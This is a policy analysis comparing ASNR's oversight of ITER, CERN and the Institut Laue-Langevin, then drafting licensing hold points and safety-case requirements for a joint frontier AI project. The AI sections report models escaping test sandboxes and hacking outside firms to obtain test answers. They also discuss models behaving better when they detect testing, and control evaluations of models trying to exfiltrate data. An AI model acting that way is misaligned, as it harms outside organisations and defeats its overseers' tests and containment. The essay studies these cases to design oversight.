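The French regulator, ASNR, deals with three research facilities that several countries own or fund together, and it has different powers over each. ITER has immunity, but its treaty binds it to French safety law. CERN has immunity and has agreed to joint supervision by France and Switzerland. The Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble has no immunity because its founders made it a French company, and its research reactor needs the same licences as any other basic nuclear installation (BNI). Comparing them shows roughly how much immunity matters in practice, although the machines also differ in how dangerous they are.

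### A French company with three national owners

France and Germany founded the Institut by treaty in 1967, and Britain joined in 1973. The treaty provided for a *société civile*, a non-commercial company under French law, rather than an international organisation, according to *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation du cinquième avenant à la convention* (Cambon, 2014), a report to the French Senate. The owners are national research bodies, including France's atomic energy commission, the CEA. France pays 34% of the owners' contributions, and Germany and Britain 33% each.

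The reactor makes neutrons for experiments on materials, and about 1,500 researchers use it each year. Its core holds about 10 kilograms of uranium and could melt, unlike anything at ITER or CERN. ASN estimated that the core contains about a hundredth of the short-lived fission products in a power reactor and a thousandth of the long-lived ones.

After a safety review in 2002, ASN demanded extensive work to strengthen the reactor against earthquakes, and the Institut had finished most of it by 2007. Cambon puts the cost of reinforcing the reactor building at 30 million euros, nearly a third of the Institut's 2013 budget.

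The Fukushima accident led to further demands. The Institut had to give its reactor a "hardened core" of equipment, as ITER did. According to the Institut Laue-Langevin's *Post-Fukushima work*, this equipment must survive an earthquake of a kind expected less than once in 20,000 years. It must also survive a flood caused by the failure of four dams upstream, one after another. Bill Stirling, then the Institut's director, called ASN's requests "very demanding" in Research Professional News' *Laboratory officials fear for future of national reactors*, which put the cost of the changes at more than 20 million euros. (This may overlap with Cambon's figure.)

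Every ten years the Institut must also review the safety of the whole reactor. After the latest review, ASN set conditions for continued operation, mainly about fire, explosions and the handling of heavy loads, according to its *Laue-Langevin Institute (ILL) periodic safety review report* (2022). To carry out its commitments from the review, the Institut shut the reactor from July 2024 to May 2025 and again from the end of October 2025. The reactor ran only two cycles of experiments in 2025, according to the Institut's *Rapport annuel Réacteur Haut Flux*, compared with a yearly average of four, according to Cambon.

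None of these accounts mentions a fine or a forced shutdown. The Institut did expensive work and gave up a good deal of research because it could not keep running the reactor without satisfying the regulator.

### The three facilities compared

| | ITER | CERN | Institut Laue-Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop work | Regulator can withhold consent at hold points and order a suspension | Host states can request a suspension | Regulator can refuse changes that affect the safety case and order a suspension |
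| Right of entry | Agreed programme that includes surprise visits | Joint visits on agreed dates | At any time |
| Penalties | Unclear, and immunity would prevent forced collection | None | Daily penalties, fines and prosecution |
| Publication of findings | Inspection letters online | Brief summaries in annual reports | Inspection letters online |
| Inspections in 2025 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Main interventions | Refusal of vessel assembly in January 2022 | None on the public record | Earthquake work after 2002, hardened core after Fukushima, conditions of 2022 |

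ASNR inspects ITER less often than the Institut, but not because of ITER's immunity. ITER's agreement with France allows up to ten routine visits a year, so ASNR could inspect both equally often. The Institut has a working reactor with fuel in it, while ITER is still being built. Immunity doesn't prevent ASNR from publishing criticism either. ASNR issued its *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 29 octobre 2025* (2025) just over two weeks after a surprise visit to ITER, as it might have done for any French operator.

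The more important difference is whether the operator needs the regulator's consent. ITER and the Institut both need it, and the regulator has made both do things they probably would not have done otherwise. CERN does not need it, and there is no public record of the authorities forcing it to change anything. This may be partly because CERN is careful and its machines are less dangerous to outsiders, and three facilities are too few to prove much. But ITER shows that an organisation can keep its immunity and still have to wait for a regulator's approval.

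Immunity matters much more after something has gone wrong. A French court could try the Institut for a safety offence, and neighbours could sue it for damage under the rules for fission reactors. Either action against ITER would require its members to agree to waive its immunity.

It also matters who pays when the host changes its laws. In 2006 France required nuclear operators to set aside assets to cover the future cost of dismantling and waste. The Institut's three governments amended their treaty in 2013 to comply, and agreed to share these costs in the usual proportions, so Germany and Britain accepted two-thirds of the cost of a law that the French parliament had passed without them. ITER's members had negotiated protection against some costs of this kind. China, Russia and the United States would be very unlikely to accept the Institut's terms for a facility in France.

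### Who appoints and pays the regulator

ASNR is an independent administrative authority, so it acts for the French state but ministers do not direct its decisions. Its five commissioners work full time for a six-year term that cannot be renewed, so they have no need to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. The President of France chose three of them, including the chair, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament chose one each, according to *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (Durliat, 2025), a set of slides by the head of ASNR's Lyon office.

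Two of the five commissioners' terms end on 9 December 2026, so new commissioners will probably take part in the decision on ITER's vacuum vessel. The French President chose one of the departing commissioners, and the president of the Assemblée nationale chose the other. ITER's other members have no say in the appointments. French politicians cannot easily dismiss or reward a commissioner, which protects those members against a politically motivated decision and local residents against political pressure to approve ITER.

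In 2025 ASNR had a budget of 380 million euros and 2,085 staff, of whom 325 were inspectors. Under a decree of April 2025, payments for its services go to the budget of the ministry for risk prevention, according to ASNR. It therefore has little reason to be lenient with operators to keep their business, but it depends on the government and parliament for its funding. A government could weaken ASNR by cutting its budget, without interfering in any of its decisions.

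### Why refusing consent is ASNR's strongest power

At an ordinary nuclear installation, ASNR first gives the operator formal notice to correct a breach by a set date. If the operator does not, ASNR can charge a daily penalty until it complies, have the work done at the operator's expense, or suspend the installation. A separate sanctions commission decides on fines. ASNR must inform the prefect and the local information commission of these measures.

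*Le décret scélérat* (Laponche, 2026) quotes an article of the French Environment Code under which some of ASNR's enforcement decisions need the approval of the minister for nuclear safety. If ASNR declares an emergency, its decision takes effect at once, but the minister can end it with a published order that gives reasons.

According to ASNR, the minister responsible for nuclear safety policy in 2025 was also the minister for industry and energy. A minister whose job included promoting nuclear power could therefore have reversed an emergency measure, but would have had to do so publicly. A reshuffle in February 2026 changed the post but left energy under the economy minister.

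Withholding consent at ITER's hold points is ASNR's most independent power, because ministers cannot overrule a refusal. It is also the power that works best against an organisation with immunity. However, ASNR can use it only while ITER still needs its consent. Once ITER has all its permits and is running, ASNR will have to rely more on orders, over which ministers may have some influence.

### The merger of ASN and IRSN

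Until the end of 2024, IRSN gave expert advice and ASN made the decisions. An act of 21 May 2024 merged the two to form ASNR on 1 January 2025. IRSN's defence experts went to the armed forces ministry, and some of IRSN's assets went to the CEA, which operates nuclear sites that ASNR regulates.

The act's purpose, according to its title, is to meet the challenge of the nuclear industry's revival. France wants to build new reactors while keeping old ones running, and specialists who can judge them are scarce. A single body can move its experts to the most urgent cases, and its decision-makers can question them directly instead of writing to another institution and waiting for a formal reply. The old system could be slow. The Institut Laue-Langevin asked to update its reactor's safety report in December 2021, and ASNR gave permission more than three and a half years later, in *Décision n° CODEP-DRC-2025-020216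 du 18 juillet 2025* (2025). It is unclear how much of that delay was due to the division between ASN and IRSN.

The objection to the merger is that it put the people who advise and the people who decide in the same organisation. An expert may be tempted to soften a criticism if their employer wants to approve a file. France has relied on advice from an interested party before. The nuclear safety service it set up in 1973 had few staff and turned to the CEA for technical advice, according to GSIEN's *Gazette nucléaire n° 300* (2023), a magazine by scientists critical of the industry. The CEA was itself developing and operating reactors. The merged regulator is separate from the operators, so the present concern is milder.

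Having a separate adviser, IRSN, made ASN's decisions on ITER easier to check. On 8 December 2021, IRSN sent ASN an opinion saying ITER had not shown that its proposed radiation protection solutions were feasible or effective. Seven weeks later, ASN refused to authorise assembly. If ASN had approved ITER's plans instead, anyone reading IRSN's opinion could have seen that ASN had overruled its advisers.

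The act tries to preserve this by requiring ASNR to publish its experts' findings with the decision they relate to, or with the draft decision if there is a public consultation. ASNR can make exceptions, and in long reviews it releases opinions in monthly batches. The first important test at ITER was fairly encouraging, because ASNR published its experts' objections to taking the vessel out of the pressure rules. But its decision did not answer all of the objections, and no outside institution had a reason to insist that it do so.

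On balance, the merger probably makes ASNR quicker and somewhat easier to pressure. ITER's application to assemble the vessel will be a better test, because the experts will have to assess the objections their former colleagues raised in 2021, and regulators in the same organisation will have to decide on the application.

### Governments that want ITER to succeed

A clause in a 2025 bill in the Assemblée nationale would have given ITER some of the exemptions from planning law that France had created for new power reactors. A committee deleted it in June. Armand (2025), in *Amendement n° CE611*, argued that the exemptions were mainly meant to speed up work before an installation received its creation decree, which ITER had received in 2012. The clause concerned land use and coastal protection and would not have weakened ITER's safety rules.

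The European Commission has mixed responsibilities too. In January 2026, Jan Panek told members of the European Parliament that ITER was still the core of Europe's fusion effort (Agence Europe, *According to European Commission, regulatory framework for nuclear fusion*). By August he was the Commission's director for nuclear energy, safety and ITER, and headed the European delegation to ITER's council. Europe can veto any attempt by the other members to instruct ITER to defy French safety law. Panek is therefore both the official best placed to advise on using that veto and responsible for getting the machine built.

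The regulator's refusal in January 2022 suggests that it can resist such pressure, but the refusal delayed little work. ASNR has not yet had to decide whether to uphold a safety objection that would cause a long delay, for which everyone would blame it.

### Members that have spent billions

The money already spent on ITER will make it harder for the regulator to refuse approval later, and the total is still growing. Europe alone budgeted about 5.6 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, according to the European Parliament. The Institut Laue-Langevin's owners have also committed a large sum. UKRI's *Green light to extend ILL operations until 2033* values the current ten-year extension at about a billion euros. The Institut still closed its reactor for most of a year to carry out safety work. Its owners knew that a review came every ten years and could plan for it, whereas ITER's members have a single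 machine that has never run.

A shortage of money can harm safety as much as having already spent too much. The letter *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (Renouveau & Démocratie, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ITER's council told the organisation to plan for a shortfall of about 170 million euros a year, about a fifth of its annual income, because several members expected to contribute less cash. The three unions that signed the letter represent staff of the European Commission and of ITER's European agency, not those of the ITER Organization itself. According to the letter, the organisation planned to cut staff positions by 6 to 8% and postpone work on about twenty systems. The contracts of the staff it dismissed in July ended on 30 November.

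The letter is about jobs and does not claim that the cuts endanger anyone, but it complains that long-serving staff left without handing over their work and that some of their knowledge may not be written down. ASNR had just criticised ITER's record-keeping, and when records are incomplete, an engineer who remembers why a weld was repaired in 2021 can be quite valuable.

### Does the regulator know enough?

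Nobody at ASNR has licensed a machine like ITER, because no other exists. Alain Bécoulet, then head of ITER's engineering, made this point a few months after the 2022 refusal in Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (2022). He said that ASN was used to seeing one fission reactor after another and could tell at once whether they were good, but that with ITER both sides were learning.

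Bécoulet also thought ITER had been too scrupulous. ASN had wanted "envelopes and margins", meaning cautious upper limits that would stay valid while the details changed. ITER had instead given it a very detailed three-dimensional model, and then had to explain every change. He said ITER was therefore considering "modifying slightly our level of communication and commitment".

This makes some sense, because a cautious limit is often a better basis for a safety case than a precise figure that will soon be out of date. But it is a worrying lesson for an operator to draw from a refusal, because a regulator that knows less about a machine than the people building it depends on them to volunteer details that might count against them.

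ASNR's lack of experience with fusion has mattered less than one might expect, because its objections in 2022 were mostly about shielding, concrete, welds and weight, which its experts know from other installations. For example, it did not need expertise in plasma physics to notice that a model of the building left out some of the equipment. Its inexperience will matter more when ITER has to show how much dust and tritium the plasma leaves in the vessel, because most of the people who can check those figures work on fusion and want ITER to run. ASNR does have its own researchers, and one of its main research sites is at Cadarache.

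### The draft decrees of 2026

A government that finds its regulator inconvenient can change the rules the regulator applies. From 12 June to 12 July 2026, the French government consulted the public on two draft decrees and a draft ministerial order about nuclear installations. Laponche, a critic of French nuclear policy, pointed out that one of the decrees would apply to every BNI, including ITER and the Institut, although its title suggested that it was for small and innovative reactors.

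The draft's main effect would be on lawsuits. Residents and associations now have two years from publication to challenge a creation decree, and the draft would cut this to six months. Many other decisions can now be challenged until two years after the installation enters service. The draft appears to remove the regulator's technical requirements from that group, so the period for challenging them would start at publication. If ASNR set a new requirement for ITER in 2027, a neighbour who thought it too weak could probably challenge it until about 2037 under the present rules, but for only six months under the draft.

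The draft would also relax the requirement on radioactive waste. An applicant must currently show that its installation is compatible with the national waste plan. Under the draft, it would only have to describe how it intends to meet the plan's aims and requirements. Laponche feared that the government's wish for speed would shorten ASNR's safety reviews too, though the articles he quotes set no new time limit for them.

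Neither decree appears to have been published in final form by early December 2026. The shorter deadlines are reasonable in one respect, since an operator can hardly plan a long project while its permits remain open to challenge. But lawsuits by outsiders are one of the few checks on a regulator that has become too accommodating, and two years is not long for a residents' group to find an expert who can read a safety file.

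ASNR says ministers are also revising the 2012 general order on the safety of nuclear installations, which it cites in its inspection letters to ITER. ITER has to follow any change in French safety law, so a reform intended for power reactors can weaken or strengthen the supervision of ITER even if no one considered the project. ASNR gives its opinion on draft decrees, but the government decides.

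### Staff who said ITER suppressed safety concerns

Regulators learn much from people inside the organisations they supervise. Several former ITER staff have said it was unwise to speak openly there. Michel Claessens gives the fullest account in *ITER* (2021), which he called a whistleblower report and updated in 2022. He was ITER's head of communications from 2011 until March 2015, when Bernard Bigot dismissed him a few weeks after becoming Director-General.

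Claessens alleged that ITER silenced or dismissed people who described its problems honestly. He quoted an email in which a former employee said ITER had dismissed him and two colleagues for refusing to install untested components. He also cited a July 2021 ASN letter about falsified welders' certificates and delays in giving information to inspectors, and claimed ITER had cancelled most of the fire protection in its nuclear buildings without telling ASN.

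Much of this is impossible to check. Most of Claessens's witnesses are anonymous, he had a grievance, and his report includes no reply from ITER to the specific charges. But he was right about the most important issue. In November 2021 he wrote that the shielding around the reactor was weaker than planned and that ASN would probably reject ITER's solution. Within three months, ASN had refused to let assembly begin.

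Two experts on beryllium, the metal then planned for the vessel's lining, complained under their own names. Kathryn Creek told Physics Today that managers had pressed her to water down her recommendations. Her husband, Robert Winkel, resigned in March 2022 and said that his supervisors had ignored his recommendations. They wanted at least four air changes an hour in the rooms where staff would handle contaminated parts, and Winkel said the design provided less than one. Creek estimated that, without proper protection, 100 of the 450 workers exposed over ITER's life could develop chronic lung disease.

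Bécoulet replied that ITER would protect people from beryllium as thoroughly as from radiation, by handling everything from the machine in sealed surroundings. He also called the original choice of beryllium "nonsense", partly because of its toxicity, and hoped to get rid of it. ITER dropped beryllium the following year, and the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report* gives dust and toxicity as reasons. Creek and Winkel seem to have been right to worry about the material, whether or not their managers treated them badly.

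Creek also said that France allowed ten times as much beryllium in workers' air as the American and European standard did. If so, ITER's duty to follow French law held it to the weaker limit, because a treaty that adopts the host state's rules includes any lax ones.

Claessens was also concerned that beryllium contains traces of uranium. In 2019 an internal group calculated that neutrons would split some of this uranium and produce radioactive iodine. It estimated that a severe accident could release at least ten times as much of this iodine as a severe accident at a power reactor. Claessens warned that the group's assumptions might be wrong, but its calculation may explain the odd mention of "fission products" in ASN's refusal letter. Replacing the beryllium with tungsten should remove most of the problem.

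The ITER Organization's *ITER Policy on Safety, Security, Quality and Environment Protection* lists nuclear safety among its first priorities, and the organization's own inspectors have criticised parts of the project. But its employees have less protection than those of a French company in disputes with their managers. Someone dismissed by the Institut Laue-Langevin can go to a French labour court, but ITER's immunity prevents its staff from doing so. They take such cases to the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Geneva, where a former head of personnel won hers in 2018, according to Claessens. ITER staff also cannot claim French unemployment benefit.

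In July 2026 the Director-General wrote to staff about the job cuts. According to Renouveau & Démocratie, he referred repeatedly to possible disciplinary proceedings against anyone who disclosed the circumstances of the dismissals. The warning concerned employment rather than safety, but it might well make an engineer hesitate to report a bad weld to ASNR.

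## What a safety licence for a joint AI project would have to cover

ITER's founding treaty places the facility's safety under French law. Designs for joint AI projects have mostly left safety to the governments that would own the projects. What an outside regulator would need to control depends partly on how developers make an AI model and when a mistake becomes hard to correct.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which the model works through enormous amounts of text and practice tasks while software adjusts the weights to improve its results. Training the most capable models, called frontier models, takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights fit on a few disks, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

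### Designs for a joint project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most drastic design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computation (they suggested 10²⁴ calculations). It would be based in a neutral country such as Singapore, and would stop building if it could not prove its models safe. But it would apparently judge the proof itself. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency that would check safety techniques, but don't explain who would run it or what it could forbid. Staff would face prison for revealing secrets, so an engineer with doubts about safety might have nobody outside the consortium to tell.

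*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a more detailed plan. The project would cost an estimated 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, mostly for data centres. Government representatives would sit on a board that operated "without formal external oversight". Independent experts would advise the board and audit whether staff followed the project's own safety framework. Their role resembles that of ITER's internal safety section, except that they would not answer to the head of the organisation. The project would be an EU body, a "Joint Undertaking", because international organisations usually take years to set up.

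The research group Forethought prefers a different model, Intelsat, which Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but the most important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The United States would hold 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes, and the founders together would have only just enough. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently approve one alone, as long as it complied with a safety policy already accepted by two-thirds of the votes. The draft names no outside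 safety regulator.

Forethought's proposal would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. The French regulator has no equivalent power at ITER. Nobody could decrypt the weights without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project, but the leaders could also use the switches to enforce a safety decision.

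Two other works treat the idea more briefly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers" to build advanced AI together before they become more dependent on others, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one condition for relaxing a treaty that restricts AI. The signatories could keep restricting the project, which comes closer to outside regulation, but the project might become powerful compared with any one of them.

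Most of these designs rely on the owners to check on each other. Seven governments already do this on ITER's council, but the French regulator, not the council, refused to let vessel assembly begin in 2022.

### Projects that already exist

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a modest joint project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over a billion euros and says work on frontier models is expected to start in the second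 quarter of 2027.

EFAI apparently grew out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission. That plan was due to start in March 2026, according to *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* called it the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world, but a billion euros is only about 3% of what the centre's own blueprint asks for. EFAI is a non-profit venture with private partners, so it will probably come under ordinary law rather than have immunities like ITER's.

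CERN, which has immunity, agreed in October 2026 to develop AI models with the French company Mistral, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*. CERN presents the partnership as AI for science, so the danger is probably small. But the work falls outside CERN's safety agreement with France and Switzerland, which covers only facilities that use ionising radiation. Mistral has no immunity, so AI law can at least apply to its share of the work.

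Other governments are cooperating on AI without building it. France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden are setting up an AI defence centre. *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes it as a place to share good practice and anticipate advances. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. No negotiations on a treaty-based project with immunity appear to have become public by early December 2026.

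### What the EU's AI Act would reach

If such a project were based in Europe, the main law on its models would be the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The technology news site The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

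Article 2(4) of the Act exempts international organisations only when they use AI for law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU and offer adequate safeguards for people's rights. A joint project that offered its models in Europe would therefore be regulated like any other provider.

The larger gap is in work that never reaches the market. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into use, except for testing in real-world conditions. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to Faegre Drinker, the models found unknown software flaws and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to get the answers to a security test. OpenAI's rival Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported that three of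 its models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

Real companies were hacked, although nobody had planned a real-world test. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies to such an escape, and that a member of the European Parliament has asked the Commission to clarify it. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By mid-October it had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models, while some lawyers argued that the law does not cover such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

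The lawyers have a reasonable case on the wording, because a real-world test normally means a test that somebody intends to carry out. The Commission can reply that the exemption exists to protect experiments, not attacks on outsiders. Whoever wins, the Commission has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell other models in Europe. But a joint project that trained a powerful model and used it only for its own research might have no product on the market.

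The Commission also has trouble finding out what developers are doing. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. The EU's cybersecurity agency did get access to some of the most capable models, but through a voluntary arrangement that took five months (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ITER, by contrast, must report incidents to the French authorities without delay.

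### What immunity would add

Article 14 binds ITER to French safety law. If the project had ITER's immunities but no equivalent article, it could refuse to send documents to the Commission, to let Commission officials into the data centre or to pay a fine.

The Commission would still have power over anything that left the project. It could bar a model from the European market, and the companies that distributed it would have to comply because they have no immunity. CERN's host states have similar power over its waste and lorries. But if the project kept its best model for its own use, the Commission could not use this power to restrict it.

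Copying Article 14 into the founding treaty would not by itself subject the project to licensing. The article works for ITER because France already had a licensing procedure for nuclear installations. The AI Act has no such procedure, so developers can train a model without approval. A treaty that bound the project to the AI Act would require it to write reports and undergo evaluations, but would give the regulator no hold points. The founders would have to put the licence in the treaty itself or persuade the host to pass a licensing law first.

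### ITER's licence, part by part

| Part of ITER's licence | Counterpart for an AI project | Why it is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Creation decree, with limits on tritium and fusion power | Licence to build data centres, with limits on computing power and rules on security | Some security features have to go into the chips and buildings from the start |
| Consent to assemble the vessel | Consent to start a large training run | Once the weights exist, someone can steal them |
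| Consent to the first deuterium plasma | Consent to use the model inside the project for AI research | Later models and tools will contain the model's work |
| Consent to the first deuterium-tritium plasma | Consent to give outsiders access | The operator can cut off access but cannot undo what users have done |
| No equivalent | Consent to release the weights or hand over a copy | Nobody can recall the copies |

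An insecure training run can cause harm before it ends, because developers now do much of the training by giving a model tasks to carry out with real software tools. Deleting the weights would not undo that harm. A finished model is also worth stealing. Its owners will have spent a great deal on it, so a regulator who asked the first questions only after training would face the pressure that ASNR may one day face over ITER's last phase.

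Outsiders are less likely to notice internal use for AI research than any other step. The model might write the code that trains its successor, choose the training data and help test the result. If it made a mistake or planted a flaw, engineers might have to search millions of lines of code to find it. Forethought's draft treaty requires members who train large models outside the project to accept checks that those models cannot do much AI research. It contains no similar check on the project's own models, unless "deploy" includes internal use. A licence should define "deploy" to include internal use.

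Releasing the weights is the only step that is completely irreversible. Users can retrain a released model to remove its safeguards, and no later decision by the regulator will affect their copies. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the project publish its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to selected firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers. This is a sensible order, but if ten firms hold the weights, someone could steal them from any of the ten. The licence should therefore require the regulator's consent for every transfer of the weights, including transfers to member governments.

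The licence would also have to name a single responsible operator. Forethought proposes that the project hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. As at ITER, the licence could hold the project responsible for its suppliers' work. It could also bind the companies directly, since they would have no immunity of their own.

Finally, the licence would have to cover what happens to the models when the project ends. France will take over ITER's reactor when the experiments end. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after competition had made it less useful to them. If a joint AI project were privatised, a buyer could acquire the weights of models that the founders had judged too dangerous to sell. The licence should either bind whoever buys the weights or require the operator to destroy them.

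### An illustrative hold point

A hold point for an AI project might follow the pattern of requirement 174-07, which governs the start of ITER's assembly. The following text is an illustration and does not come from any law or treaty.

Under the licence, the operator would need the regulator's consent before starting any training run expected to bring a model's total above 10²⁷ calculations. A run would start when the operator first changed the model's weights on any equipment, and all earlier training of the same model would count towards the total. At least 90 days before the planned start, the operator would have to send the regulator a file that predicts the model's dangerous capabilities at each quarter of the run, with margins of error, and compares earlier predictions with results. The file would also have to show that the model could not get out of its training and test environments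 even if it tried, that no single employee, contractor or member state could copy the weights, and how quickly staff could stop the run and disconnect the equipment. If a measured capability exceeded the predicted margin, the operator would have to stop the run and apply again. The regulator would have to answer within 90 days and give reasons, and silence would count as a refusal. It could refuse because the file left an important question open.

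The threshold in the first paragraph comes from Forethought's draft treaty. A million chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach it in about a month. This threshold is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023, and they expected regulators to lower theirs as developers learned to do more with less computation. A fixed threshold would soon become outdated, so the regulator would need the power to change it, as ASN could change its requirements for ITER without a new decree.

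The second paragraph is there because at ITER the regulator's conduct did not match the published rule on when assembly began. An AI developer would have more room for such disputes, because it could call a training run an experiment or train a model in several stages that each fell below the limit.

The fourth paragraph has no counterpart in requirement 174-07. Engineers can predict the weight of steel plates fairly accurately from drawings, but developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. The consent therefore has to lapse if the prediction of the model's capabilities turns out to be wrong.

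The fifth paragraph gives the regulator a deadline, which ASNR does not have. Without one, an official from a rival member state could hold up the project indefinitely by never replying. Treating silence as a refusal protects the public in the meantime, and the duty to give reasons helps the other members tell a safety objection from a political one.

### What the safety case would contain

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that other, trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe.

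Different arguments suit different hold points. Before training there is no model to examine, so the case has to rest on predicted abilities and on the controls around the run. Arguments based on control also suit internal use, because the operator can watch everything the model does. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a model that might try to smuggle secret data out of a company. A team builds a version of the model that does try, and tests whether the safeguards catch it. The developer then has to argue that this version attacks as effectively as the real model could, and that the safeguards will work at least as well in ordinary use as in the test.

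A licence to release a model's weights could not rely on control, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Trust in the model's behaviour would be little better, because they can also retrain it. The operator would have to show that the model could not do serious harm in anyone's hands, even after further training. A very capable model could probably never meet this test, and the regulator should be ready to refuse its release permanently.

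The escapes of July 2026 show how a safety case can fail. One written in June might well have cited OpenAI's sealed test environment as evidence, and it would have been wrong because the models found flaws that nobody knew about. Writing about the Large Hadron Collider, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that the chance that an argument is mistaken can matter more than the risk calculated in it. A good AI safety case would therefore combine several safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

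An AI project could demonstrate its safety in stages, as ITER plans to, by testing models of increasing size. Good results at one stage would be weaker evidence about the next than they are at ITER, because a model, unlike a plasma, may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and behave better during the test. The regulator would need to run its own tests, which the developer had not seen and could not have trained the model to pass.

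### Who has to prove what

Anthropic has circulated a bill in the US Congress that takes nearly the opposite approach. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

ASN could not have met that standard in January 2022. It refused to let assembly go ahead because proof of safety was missing, rather than because a danger had been demonstrated, and any harm to the public was more than a decade away. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a judge would almost certainly have allowed assembly to proceed.

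The case for putting the burden of proof on the government is weaker for the largest training runs than for ordinary models, because the developer of a very large model holds nearly all the evidence. A regulator cannot easily prove that an untrained model will be dangerous, and by the time the danger is imminent, the weights may already be elsewhere. There are still reasonable arguments for putting the burden on the government. Officials can be ignorant, slow or vindictive, and a court is a useful check on them. Wrongly refusing a licence can also harm people, such as patients who wait longer for a drug that a better model would have helped to find.

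The bill's approach would fail for a project with immunity because no national court could hear the case unless the members agreed. A hold point doesn't need a court, but the project should have some way to appeal, perhaps to an arbitrator who must rule within weeks.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Regulators can set radiation limits in millisieverts, but AI has no similar unit of risk. Developers can count calculations or score a model on tests, but neither figure measures the harm the model might do. A regulator could therefore approve a model without being able to say how safe it was. The lack of a unit would be less of an obstacle to refusing a model, since most of ASN's objections in 2022 were about missing or outdated work rather than a dose above a limit. But it would make consent harder to give consistently, and make it easier for either side to claim that the regulator had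 changed the requirements.

A dangerous AI model in Singapore could also do as much damage in Brazil, or anywhere else, as in Singapore. A tritium leak at ITER would mostly affect people in Provence, so the French regulator protects the people to whom it ultimately answers. The reach of the possible harm makes AI more comparable to the black holes that some people feared CERN would create, and no regulator was responsible for that risk.

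Copying is a bigger practical problem. If the host state refused ITER a licence, its members could not quickly build the reactor in another country, but an AI project could send its code and data to a data centre elsewhere. Forethought proposes spreading the data centres over several countries, with half of the capacity in the United States. If each host applied its own law, the operator could move a run to the country with the most lenient rules. The licence would therefore have to cover the model wherever it is, with one set of rules for every site.

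Someone would then have to check for unlicensed runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for this, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Until they are, a regulator would rely heavily on the operator's records and on inspectors in the data centres. Control over the supply of chips would help somewhat, because only a few countries can make them or the machines that produce them. A supplier could refuse to deliver more, much as France could keep tritium from ITER. But the operator could keep using the chips it had, which last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

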